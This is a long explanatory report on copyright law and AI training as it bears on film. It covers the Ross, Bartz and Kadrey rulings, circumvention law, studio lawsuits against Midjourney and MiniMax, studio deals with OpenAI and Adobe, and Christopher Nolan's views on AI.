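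Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge, had ruled in February 2025 that Ross infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) recounts that he had earlier refused to decide fair use without a trial, so he changed his mind on the same facts. Bibas found that the second and third fair use factors favored Ross, because headnotes are not very creative and Ross's users never saw them, but he thought the purpose of the use and the market harm outweighed both. He counted harm to a potential market for AI training data as well as to Westlaw itself.

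On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross went to the contractor after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, and that the copying hurt an emerging market for training licences, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. The appeal judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best", TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reported. They accepted that training was an intermediate step but focused on the resulting product, a search service that competed with Westlaw. This weakens the developers' argument, which depends on judging the training separately from what the company sells.

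The judges' holding was narrow. They found that Ross used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose" and aspired to compete directly. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) overstates the ruling by presenting it as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The judges also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted, although copyright lawyers expected others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

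Opinion on the ruling is divided. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the side of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) and argues that the headnotes should not have had copyright protection.

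A studio could easily answer that last objection, because nobody doubts that a feature film is original, but it would have more trouble proving competition. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross competed more directly with the owner than the big AI companies do with the owners suing them. Some law firms cancelled Westlaw and bought Ross, whereas few people have decided not to see *The Odyssey* because they had an AI video app. The ruling also doesn't bind federal courts in California or New York, where owners have brought most of the major AI lawsuits.

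### Do competing works count as harm?

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on training language models. The AI company won on that question in both cases, but the judges' reasons contradict each other.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was highly transformative and a fair use. The authors feared that it would lead to a flood of competing books, and Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. He also held that copyright did not entitle authors to a market for licensing their books for AI training.

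In *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors sued over Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. To overcome that finding, the authors needed a clear victory on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), but they had no real proof that text written by Llama was crowding out their books. Chhabria thought they could have won with better evidence. He rejected Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren, because a child can't produce countless competing books in almost no time. He wrote that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances, and limited his ruling to the 13 authors who sued.

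| Judge and case | Does a lost training fee count as harm? | Does competition count, if the product copies nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Bibas, *Ross* | Yes, even in a potential market | Yes, for a direct rival to Westlaw; the software generated no new works |
| Alsup, *Bartz* | No | No |
| Chhabria, *Kadrey* | No | Yes, if the owner can prove it |

Chhabria rejected the lost-fee argument as circular. A copier who doesn't pay has cost the owner a fee only if the owner had a right to charge one, which is what the court is trying to decide. Owners can reasonably reply that in 1994 the federal appeals court in New York held that judges should count lost fees in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and that AI companies are already paying for films. On this view, each training licence a studio signs makes its next lawsuit a little stronger, so Nolan's talk in February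 of monetizing copyrights fits the legal argument better than a flat refusal to license.

Chhabria's market dilution theory would fit some films better than others. He guessed that AI-written novels would do little harm to famous authors but could stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. By the same reasoning, a Christopher Nolan film would be about the weakest evidence a studio could bring. An unknown director's low-budget thriller would be much stronger evidence, since a viewer looking for any thriller might settle for an AI-generated one.

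A studio would have to prove this with figures. It might compare sales of such thrillers before and after video generators became popular, using a genre that the generators handle badly as a control. The AI company would blame any decline on changing tastes or streaming prices. It could also argue that a model trained only on licensed footage, as Adobe says its video model was, would hurt sales just as much. If so, the harm comes from the technology and not from copying the studio's films. This seems to me the hardest objection for the owners to answer, and neither judge had to resolve it.

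The next major test is a group of lawsuits in New York by news publishers and authors against OpenAI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, accepts that OpenAI used the plaintiffs' works without permission and says fair use is the key issue. In a brief to the court, it argues that counting market dilution or lost training fees as harm misreads the fourth fair use factor, which is the use's effect on the market for the original work.

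Studios can usually bring helpful evidence that the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked, because video and image generators have produced recognisable film characters on request. The *Bartz* authors did not complain that Claude had reproduced their books, and Alsup said it would have been a different case if they had. In *Kadrey*, experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books.

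### Why did pirated copies matter?

Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that the court found Anthropic's AI training to be fair use, but not its building of pirate libraries. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion because it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

Alsup reached this result by judging each of Anthropic's uses of the books separately. The company had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Alsup considered that fair use, since Anthropic had paid for each book and replaced the paper copy with a digital one. But Anthropic also kept the pirated books in a permanent library, including some it might never use for training. Alsup reasoned that each pirated copy took the place of one Anthropic could have bought, and that later using a copy lawfully did not excuse pirating it.

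The settlement, which the court approved in July 2026, resolved claims over how Anthropic got the books and kept them. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, so it is misleading for Mills to call the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. Anthropic paid roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. At that rate, a company that had pirated 1,000 films would owe $3 million, a small fraction of what one blockbuster costs to make. A studio would demand much more, and a settlement doesn't oblige any judge to use the same figure.

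Chhabria separated the steps less sharply and judged the downloading by its eventual purpose, which was training. According to PayAuthors, Meta downloaded the pirate library LibGen in October 2022 and decided in spring 2023 to train on it, after employees had escalated licensing talks to Mark Zuckerberg. Meta had used torrents, a file-sharing method in which a downloader's computer often sends pieces of the file to other people. Chhabria left for later the claim that Meta had distributed books this way, which would not have helped train a model.

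If an AI company torrented the bootleg of *The Odyssey* that circulated in July 2026 and kept the file, it would face a serious risk of liability under Alsup's approach. If it processed the film for training and then deleted it, it could argue that it had not built a library. It is less clear how the rulings apply to scenes that fans have posted on ordinary video sites, because neither judge considered such copies. The fans may have had no right to post them, but the AI company didn't get them from a pirate site.

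### Breaking the lock on a disc or stream

Anthropic's lawful method of buying and scanning printed books works less well for films because studios encrypt their DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and the major streaming services encrypt their films. A company usually has to break this encryption before it can train AI on a film.

Section 1201 of Title 17 makes it an offence, separate from copying, to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York held, in a case about software for decrypting DVDs, that fair use concerns what people do with a work and does not excuse circumvention. A company could therefore be liable for circumventing a film's access controls even if a court ruled that training on the film was lawful.

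The Ninth Circuit applied the ban on decrypting discs to VidAngel, a company that bought films on disc, decrypted them and streamed versions without the sex and swearing. VidAngel argued that anyone who buys a disc may decrypt it. The judges disagreed in 2017, holding that the buyer gets permission only to watch the film on an authorised player. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that bought one Blu-ray of every film in a studio's catalogue to decrypt them.

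Damages for breaking encryption are modest, at $200 to $2,500 for each act. In 2019, a jury ordered VidAngel to pay $62.4 million over 819 titles, but only about $1 million of that was for breaking encryption, and the rest was for infringement. The ban on breaking encryption appeals to studios mainly because they don't have to win the argument about market harm. But they must show that the company decrypted something, which means finding out where it got the film.

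Courts disagree about whether breaking a digital lock is unlawful when it has no link to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court, has required such a link, which would help a company whose training was fair use. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Hollywood and Silicon Valley, has rejected that requirement.

Section 1201 may not stop AI companies from copying film scenes on YouTube. It bans people from breaking locks on access, but it doesn't ban the act of breaking a lock that only prevents copying. Anyone can watch most YouTube videos for free, so an AI company would argue that YouTube's technical measures control only copying. Record labels have argued the opposite against the music generator Suno, which they accuse of ripping songs from YouTube. Canadian news publishers brought circumvention claims against Anthropic in October 2026, Mills reports, so judges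 will probably say more about what counts as a lock.

An exemption lets researchers at non-profit universities decrypt films for data mining under strict conditions. It doesn't cover a company building a commercial video generator.

### What has Washington done?

In May 2025, the US Copyright Office released a long pre-publication report on generative AI training, taking a position somewhat closer to the studios' than to the AI companies'. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) accurately summarizes the report as finding that some training may be fair use and some may not, but leaves out most of what would interest a film studio.

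The Office thought that training would often be transformative, to a degree that depended on the model's purpose. It accepted market dilution as a form of harm several weeks before Chhabria did, though it admitted that the question was new. It also counted lost licence fees as harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It concluded that a company probably goes beyond fair use if it uses vast numbers of works to make commercial content that competes with them, especially if it obtained the works illegally. A video generator trained on pirated films would fit this description closely.

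Judges don't have to follow the Copyright Office's view, and the White House dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out. She challenged the dismissal in court. In March 2026 the administration took the view that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but it recommended leaving the question to the courts.

In September 2026, Ross pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost later that month.

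The main bills before Congress deal with disclosure. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained AI on its works. That would help a studio a good deal with evidence, but it would not settle whether the training was lawful.

### Does the finished model contain the film?

If a trained model is itself a copy of a film, the model's owner may be infringing copyright every time they copy or distribute the model, however long ago it was trained. Training a model in a country with lenient laws would also become less useful, because bringing the model into a stricter country could be an infringement there.

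The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument because the model had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs. She later allowed Getty to appeal.

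A week after the London ruling, the Munich court in GEMA's case against OpenAI decided the opposite about song lyrics. ChatGPT had produced recognisable lyrics from nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI said that its models held no songs, only patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The judges thought the lyrics were too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence. They held that a model contains lyrics if simple prompts can make it reproduce them, even if it stores them as probabilities instead of words.

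The two courts applied different laws and had different evidence. The Munich judges could compare specific lyrics with the model's output. Getty's case on this point was about the model itself and did not depend on showing that particular photographs could be recovered from it.

American law may allow courts to find either that an AI model is a copy of the works it was trained on or that it is not. The statute defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, either directly or with a machine. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a group of artists to proceed with a claim that Stable Diffusion itself contained their work, but he did not decide whether the claim was correct. The Copyright Office has said that a model's internal numbers can be a copy of a work the model has memorised.

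Stable Diffusion is technically the closest of these systems to a video generator, since both learn by removing noise from images. That makes the London ruling awkward for studios. But a model is more likely to memorise a famous film shot than an ordinary one, and a studio that could reproduce such a shot with a simple text prompt would have evidence close to GEMA's.

It could not prove in this way that the model contained the whole film, but it might not need to. Copying a substantial part of a work is enough for infringement, and a few seconds could qualify if they were distinctive. US judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, which here would mean the model. A judge would probably hesitate to destroy a product worth billions of dollars over one shot, but the risk would give an AI company a strong reason to settle.

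## What have the studios done to protect their films, and what have they licensed?

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are doing part of what Nolan asks. They have sued two AI companies, each over both unlicensed training and the software's output. But the cases center on famous characters, which many films don't have, and most other studios have sent letters without suing. Disney has also made the most prominent AI deals. None of the deals announced so far appears to let an outside company train a public video generator on a studio's films.

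### Who has sued whom?

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney on 11 June 2025. No major Hollywood studio had sued a generative AI company before, according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). Warner Bros. sued Midjourney separately that September. In the same month, all three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Hailuo AI, an app that makes images and short videos.

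| Case | Filed | What the studios object to | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | June 2025 | Training and outputs | Midjourney must hand over its training data |
| Warner Bros. v. Midjourney | September 2025 | Training and outputs | Merged with the case above in November 2025 |
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. MiniMax | September 2025 | Training and outputs | A judge refused to dismiss it in May 2026 |

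The major studios don't appear to have filed another AI case since. *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), published at the end of August by the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, also lists a case from a smaller film company. Alcon Entertainment, a producer of *Blade Runner 2049*, sued Tesla in October 2024 over a picture shown at its robotaxi launch. Alcon says it had refused permission to use the film, and that Tesla then used an AI image generator to make a lookalike. The case is about that one output, not how the generator was trained. Alcon also sued Warner Bros. Discovery, which hosted the launch on its studio lot.

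Most earlier copyright cases against AI developers were about training language models. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) noted that the studios had instead focused mainly on the outputs, although all three complaints also allege that the AI companies scraped and copied films and other works without permission.

The studios had a practical reason for this. A lawyer can type "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", one of the prompts in the Midjourney complaint, and save the resulting picture, but proving what went into the model is much harder. Still, only a ruling on training would address Nolan's complaint, because if the studios won only on outputs, Midjourney could block requests for Chewbacca and keep using the same model.

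### Midjourney's training data

The studios' most useful win so far is access to Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September 2026, which the two sides had negotiated. Midjourney must give the studios' outside lawyers and experts a copy, in cloud storage they control, of all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copy must include the captions and any surviving embedding vectors, which are lists of numbers that software uses to compare pictures. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios can question that person.

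The studios' experts could then search the data directly for their films, perhaps with the kind of fingerprinting software that YouTube uses to recognise copied scenes. They would no longer have to guess from a picture of Darth Vader whether Midjourney had trained on *Star Wars* or on fan art. As far as the public record shows, no studio has had evidence this good about an AI company before.

But the judge didn't approve the order until more than 15 months after Disney and Universal sued. According to the law firm McKool Smith, most evidence-gathering was originally due to end on 21 September 2026, eight days before the order, so the timetable has presumably slipped. Directors may not learn much from the data, because it goes to the studios' lawyers and experts, not the guild. A director would probably find out that Midjourney had used her film only if the studio told her or the evidence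 came up in open court.

Midjourney also tried to narrow the case in July 2026, when it asked the judge to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim, which would make it responsible for infringing pictures its users create. It relies on *Cox*, a Supreme Court decision from March that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios answered in August that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not decided the motion by mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins, the studios' separate claim that it copied their works itself would remain.

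### The MiniMax ruling

On 22 May 2026 Stanley Blumenfeld Jr., a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the MiniMax case. He wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes the claims in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a case. Blumenfeld did not decide whether MiniMax had infringed anything or whether its training was fair use.

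The fullest public summary is *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), by the entertainment law firm Loeb & Loeb. MiniMax's two companies, one in Shanghai and one in Singapore, first argued that an American court had no power over them. Blumenfeld rejected this because they had applied to register MINIMAX as a trademark in the United States, which was enough of a connection at this stage.

They then argued that the studios had not shown valid copyrights in the characters, as opposed to the films. Blumenfeld relied on *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about a man who built Batmobile replicas. The Ninth Circuit held in that case that copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the whole work. Blumenfeld found that dozens of characters in the complaint met that test.

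Finally, the defendants argued that the studios had no workable theory of infringement. Blumenfeld accepted the studios' sample pictures as plausible evidence that Hailuo readily produces infringing images on request, and he also allowed the training claim to proceed. The contributory infringement claim survived because of MiniMax's advertising. MiniMax had marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and promoted it with AI-made pictures of the studios' characters. It also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to the law firm Offit Kurman.

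The training claim may still face problems over where the copying took place. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026) reports that the Singapore company, Nanonoble, argued that it had trained its models outside the United States, where American copyright law doesn't apply. That argument could return once there is evidence of the location. Getty Images dropped its training claim in London over much the same problem. If a developer did all its training in China, a studio might be able to sue only over outputs.

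### Films without a Batman

The focus on characters suits some of Nolan's films much better than others. Warner Bros. owns the *Dark Knight* trilogy, and Batman is one of the characters in its case against Midjourney. But Universal can't claim to own Robert Oppenheimer, who was a real physicist, or Odysseus, who is more than 2,500 years old. It owns the particular images, dialogue and music in its two films. Universal could object to an AI-generated video of a Greek sailor in a storm only if the video closely resembled *The Odyssey*.

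Most dramas are in the same position. A film about a divorce has characters, but few viewers would recognise them from a single picture, and a judge might not find them distinctive enough to protect separately. The training claim is the one that matters to directors of such films, because an AI company copies a quiet drama in the same way as a superhero film. So a settlement in which Midjourney promised to stop drawing the studios' characters would be a good result for Disney but would barely help most of the guild's members.

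### Letters to Google and ByteDance

Studios have also sent demands without suing. In September 2025 Disney told Character.AI, a chatbot company, to take down bots that imitated its characters, and the company removed them. In December 2025 Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, accusing it of copying Disney's works to train its models and of producing Disney characters. Disney said it had first complained months earlier without result. Google replied that the companies have a "mutually beneficial relationship" and would keep talking, as quoted in VCPost's *Disney Files a Cease-and-Desist Against Google Over AI Copyright* (2025). Disney does not appear to have sued Google. It sells a lot of films and advertising through Google's services, so suing Google could cost it much more than suing Midjourney.

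The studios' biggest joint effort was against ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0, which produced clips of Spider-Man and other studio characters in February 2026. Disney, Paramount, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures all sent cease-and-desist letters. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group for the major studios, followed on 20 February with its first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA gave ByteDance a week to list in writing the steps it had taken.

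Disney also objected that ByteDance had trained Seedance on its works without permission, according to IO+'s *Disney forces Chinese AI tool to bow to copyright law* (2026).

On 17 August 2026 the MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding. It covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream across TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, and commits both sides to further work on safeguards. They haven't published the safeguards. Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chief executive, said talks had already produced "meaningful guardrails", according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*.

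The agreement is progress on recreations but probably not on training. eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) notes that the MPA had earlier complained about training too, and that the agreement doesn't resolve the dispute over training data, licensing or compensation. If ByteDance did train Seedance on studio films, the agreement as publicly described doesn't require it to retrain the model or pay for the films.

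Owners of YouTube videos have challenged ByteDance's training more directly. In October 2026 a judge ruled that the company must face a lawsuit accusing it of scraping YouTube videos to train a video generator called MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The studios have far more money for lawyers than most people who post videos on YouTube. They may have preferred quick safeguards to a long case against a Chinese company, but that choice would concern their characters rather than films in general.

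### Lionsgate's private model

Lionsgate made the first big AI deal by a Hollywood studio in September 2024, when it agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its library of more than 20,000 films and television programmes. The model was for Lionsgate's own use. Michael Burns, the studio's vice chairman, expected it to save "millions and millions of dollars", first on storyboards and then on visual effects. Neither company announced any payment to the directors of the films in the library.

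A year later, TheWrap reported that the plan had run into difficulties. One was that the library was too small. If each of its 20,000 titles has 1,000 shots, which is a rough guess, the library would yield 20 million clips. If 4% of those passed filters as strict as NVIDIA's, 800,000 would be left, compared with the 200 million that NVIDIA used. Another difficulty was that Lionsgate's rights in its films might not cover everything an AI model could do with the actors in them.

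A studio can avoid the first problem by starting from a general model and adjusting it with its own films, but the private model then depends on whatever the AI company used to train the general one. Runway, for example, seems to have searched YouTube for film scenes. A studio could therefore license its own films properly and still benefit from the unlicensed use of other studios' films.

### Disney's deal with OpenAI

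On 11 December 2025, the day after its letter to Google, Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI. According to Disney (2025), users of OpenAI's video generator, Sora, would be able to make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and some of the videos would appear on Disney+. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The announcement did not describe the deal as a licence to train on Disney's films.

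The deal lasted a little over three months. OpenAI said on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the two companies abandoned the partnership. The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) reported, citing insiders, that the companies had never finalised the investment and no money had changed hands. 404 Media, a technology news site critical of the project, noted that users never got to make anything with the characters.

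Nolan asked in February how the deal's money would reach union members, but there would have been no licence fee to share. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI was to pay Disney entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Warrants can become very valuable if a company's share price rises, but the profit might come years later and would depend on much more than the use of characters such as Mickey Mouse. The warrants also might not have counted towards any director's residuals, because it is hard to see which film's receipts would have included them.

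The warrants would also have given Disney a financial interest in OpenAI's success that conflicted with its lawsuits. In those suits, Disney argues that AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted works. OpenAI relies heavily on the opposite argument, so a clear win for Disney could have reduced the value of its stake in OpenAI.

### The deal with Adobe

After its deal with OpenAI collapsed, Disney said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms", according to ScreenHub's *Disney exits major deal with OpenAI following sudden closure of Sora*. On 9 November 2026, two days after the first reports of Nolan's podcast interview, Disney announced a multi-year alliance with Adobe.

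Adobe will build generative models for Disney's own properties and train them on character attributes, environments and visual styles, according to Sugue (2026) in *Adobe & Disney strike multi-year AI creative alliance*. Disney will use Adobe's tools to explore concepts and for parts of film production, as well as in theme parks and on cruise ships. The deal involves training, but for private models. Adobe says it licensed or made the data for its latest Firefly video model, which makes it a safer partner than most for a studio that is suing other AI companies over scraping.

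Because the models are private, Disney probably wouldn't have to notify the directors' guild of the deal. But directors have a stake in these models, because they help create the "visual style" of Disney's films, and a model trained on a film's style could help make the sequel without its director. The published descriptions of the deal don't mention paying directors or asking the directors of existing films for consent.

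Disney called its AI work with Adobe "human-centered and artist-led", according to *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026). Lang (2026) was more critical in *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*, contrasting the company's spending on automation with its layoffs and cost-cutting. Both accounts could be accurate, because artists can lead a project even if it employs fewer of them.

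### What do the studios do with AI themselves?

Netflix says it has used generative AI in roughly 300 of its releases, eWeek reported. Disney's new chief technology officer, Karandeep Anand, has met resistance in trying to get the company's divisions to adopt a single approach to AI, according to Cheng (2026) in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming*. Several start-ups in this year's Disney accelerator programme work on AI, including for film-making.

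Midjourney has asked the court to make Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. reveal how they use AI, arguing that if they train models on other people's work, this is "powerful evidence" that their industry considers it fair. It also accuses them of "unclean hands", a legal doctrine that lets a court refuse some remedies to a party that has behaved badly in the same matter. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has called the request for disclosure a "fishing expedition", according to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026).

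In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their AI use but rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or legally privileged, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Midjourney asked for a review of the ruling. It has not publicly shown that any of the three studios trained a model on other people's films without permission.

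A studio that buys tools from companies that scraped their training data makes its own lawsuits a little harder to win, and at the least exposes itself to embarrassing questions from opposing lawyers. The guild could therefore reasonably argue that using only properly licensed tools would protect the studios' copyrights as well as the guild's members.

### When does a director gain?

A studio can make money from AI by suing an infringer, selling a training licence or cutting the cost of production. Suppose each of these would bring it $5 million. (The figure is invented.)

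If the money comes from cheaper production, the studio keeps it all. The director's residuals stay the same because the film earns no more. She may gain if the studio can afford a film it would otherwise have turned down. But if the studio replaces ten days of filming with generated footage, an assistant director who would have worked those days loses ten days' pay.

If the money comes from a training licence, the studio again keeps it all unless the guild wins a share. If that share matched the 2% free-streaming rate, the director and her team would split $100,000. The AI company could use the film to improve a product that competes with her next film.

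If the studio sues and wins $5 million in damages, no published contract term gives the director a share of that either. But she benefits if the AI company has to withdraw its product or start paying for films, because that protects the receipts her residuals depend on. A lawsuit is therefore the only one of these choices that helps her without a new contract term, but it is also the slowest and riskiest for the studio.

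Lawsuits can also end in licensing deals. An AI company that is losing in court may offer to pay for future use, as some companies sued by record labels have done, and a studio's executives would have good reason to accept. A lawsuit that a director supported might therefore lead to her film being lawfully used as training data.

### The studios' side of it

Studios can fairly reply that they have obligations to their shareholders as well as a contract with the directors' guild, so they can't ignore a new source of income or a cheaper way of making films just because some film-makers dislike it. But under American company law, courts give executives wide freedom to make business decisions in good faith, so the duty to shareholders rarely forces a studio to license its films. A studio that refused because it wanted to keep the trust of its best directors would be well within that freedom.

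The studios also say they need AI tools and that using them is consistent with suing AI companies. When Disney sued Midjourney, its chief lawyer, Horacio Gutierrez, said the company was optimistic about AI but that "piracy is piracy". Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, said the OpenAI deal would extend the company's storytelling "while respecting and protecting creators and their works", according to Disney. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, has argued that AI can make films "better, not just cheaper". As an example, he said AI tools had helped the crew of the Argentine series *El Eternauta* finish a shot of a collapsing building ten times faster than usual, on a budget that couldn't otherwise have covered it.

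That is a good argument for using AI, and many directors would accept it, but it doesn't address Nolan's request that the studios control what happens to the films they already own.

Some film-makers have had a say in the studios' plans. Kathleen Kennedy, the former head of Lucasfilm, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute's film school, led private meetings of executives and creative people that produced a proposed framework in August 2026 for using AI while keeping people in control (Brower, 2026, *Hollywood's Secret AI Plan; Disney's 'Edgy' Tinker Bell Era; DGA v. WGA*). The participants are anonymous, so directors can't tell who, if anyone, represented them.

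### The studios that have not sued

Paramount, Sony and Netflix wrote to ByteDance but have not joined the lawsuits. Lionsgate chose to work with an AI company, and Amazon, which owns MGM, develops AI models itself. Universal and Warner Bros., which own most of Nolan's films, have been more protective than most studios.

A studio can have a sensible reason not to sue. If Disney wins a ruling that unlicensed training is unlawful, Sony can rely on the same reasoning without having paid for the case, and if Disney loses, Sony hasn't spent anything. But the three-year limit on copyright claims keeps running. While Sony waits for a decision, it could lose the right to sue over films that an AI company copied in early 2024, unless it discovered the copying later or has a private agreement to pause the time limit.

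Mergers could change which studios sue. When Netflix agreed in December 2025 to buy Warner Bros. for more than $80 billion, McKool Smith noted that the effect on the Midjourney case was unclear. Paramount later replaced Netflix as the buyer. *David Zaslav Just Made a $59 Million Move* (Kundu, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the merger was still planned and Warner Bros. was facing "major trouble".

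If Paramount takes over, it will control one of the three studios suing Midjourney and MiniMax, and could continue the cases or settle them. Its chief executive, David Ellison, is the son of Larry Ellison, who has backed the bid and whose company Oracle sells huge amounts of computing power to AI developers, including OpenAI. The family would then have financial interests on both sides of the argument about training. Paramount might still pursue the lawsuits, since Midjourney is a small company and the Ellisons would own the rights to Batman.

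A merged studio would also have more debt, and so more reason to seek quick income from a licence or savings from AI. But it could charge much more for two libraries together than either studio could for one, and an AI company would find it harder to do without them. Directors would benefit from the higher price only if they received a share of it. They would also have one fewer studio to take their next film to if they disliked how the new owner treated the last one.

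## What else has Nolan said about AI, and which filmmakers disagree?

Since 2023, Nolan has complained that companies talk about AI as if it acted by itself, so that nobody has to answer for the results. He accepts that it can be useful in making films. Several famous directors are more enthusiastic about AI than he is, but most have talked about using it, not about what developers train it on. The main exception is James Cameron, who thinks the law should apply to what an AI system produces, not to its training.

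### The *Oppenheimer* interviews

Nolan was already making the argument while promoting *Oppenheimer*, his film about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. In a June 2023 interview with WIRED, quoted in Giant Freakin Robot's *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI*, he said that companies had used algorithms, and were now using AI, "as a means of evading responsibility for their actions". He thought the biggest danger was that people would attribute "godlike characteristics" to AI and excuse themselves from responsibility.

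A month later, on a panel after a preview screening in New York, Nolan said he expected AI to control nuclear weapons one day. If people could treat it as separate from whoever programmed or used it, he said, "then we're doomed". According to Geraghty, in *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*, he also criticised people in his own business for talking about algorithms but not wanting to take responsibility for what the algorithms do. He linked this to that summer's Hollywood strikes, in which AI was one of the issues in dispute.

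Nolan's quoted remarks from 2023 don't mention copyright. Weiss reports in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own “Oppenheimer Moment”* that Nolan told the New York audience AI was "already a very powerful tool" for visual effects. He has therefore accepted AI as a film-making tool for as long as he has complained about the companies.

### What did he say in 2026?

By February 2026 Nolan was president of a union about to negotiate a contract, and his concerns had become more practical. He told Deadline that directors had "excellent protections", "but that's not enough", because they also needed a voice in how AI was used. One of his examples, according to *Christopher Nolan Says Directors Aren’t Entirely Protected Against AI*, was streaming companies' use of AI to decide when to interrupt a film for advertising and which advert to show. Nolan said this might look like a simple business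 decision but had huge effects on directors' creative rights. He also worried about what AI companies would do if they became film distributors.

Neither problem has much to do with training. A studio could fully protect its copyrights and still license a film to a service that puts an advert in the middle of a scene.

In July, while promoting *The Odyssey*, Nolan talked more about audiences. He told The Telegraph that AI was hitting film-making at "exactly the wrong time", a remark Lindsay (2026) reported on 10 July in *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*. *Sir Christopher Nolan thinks young people reject 'AI slop'* reports his reasoning that, after years of moving towards "heavily virtual environments", people were becoming interested in more tactile storytelling again. He was encouraged that two young directors, Curry Barker of *Obsession* and Kane Parsons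 of *Backrooms*, had chosen practical effects over AI.

Nolan said in an interview with the news agency AFP in Paris that he had never seen a technology that investors and tech companies had adopted so successfully and the public had "so thoroughly rejected". Oman Observer published the interview as *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan*.

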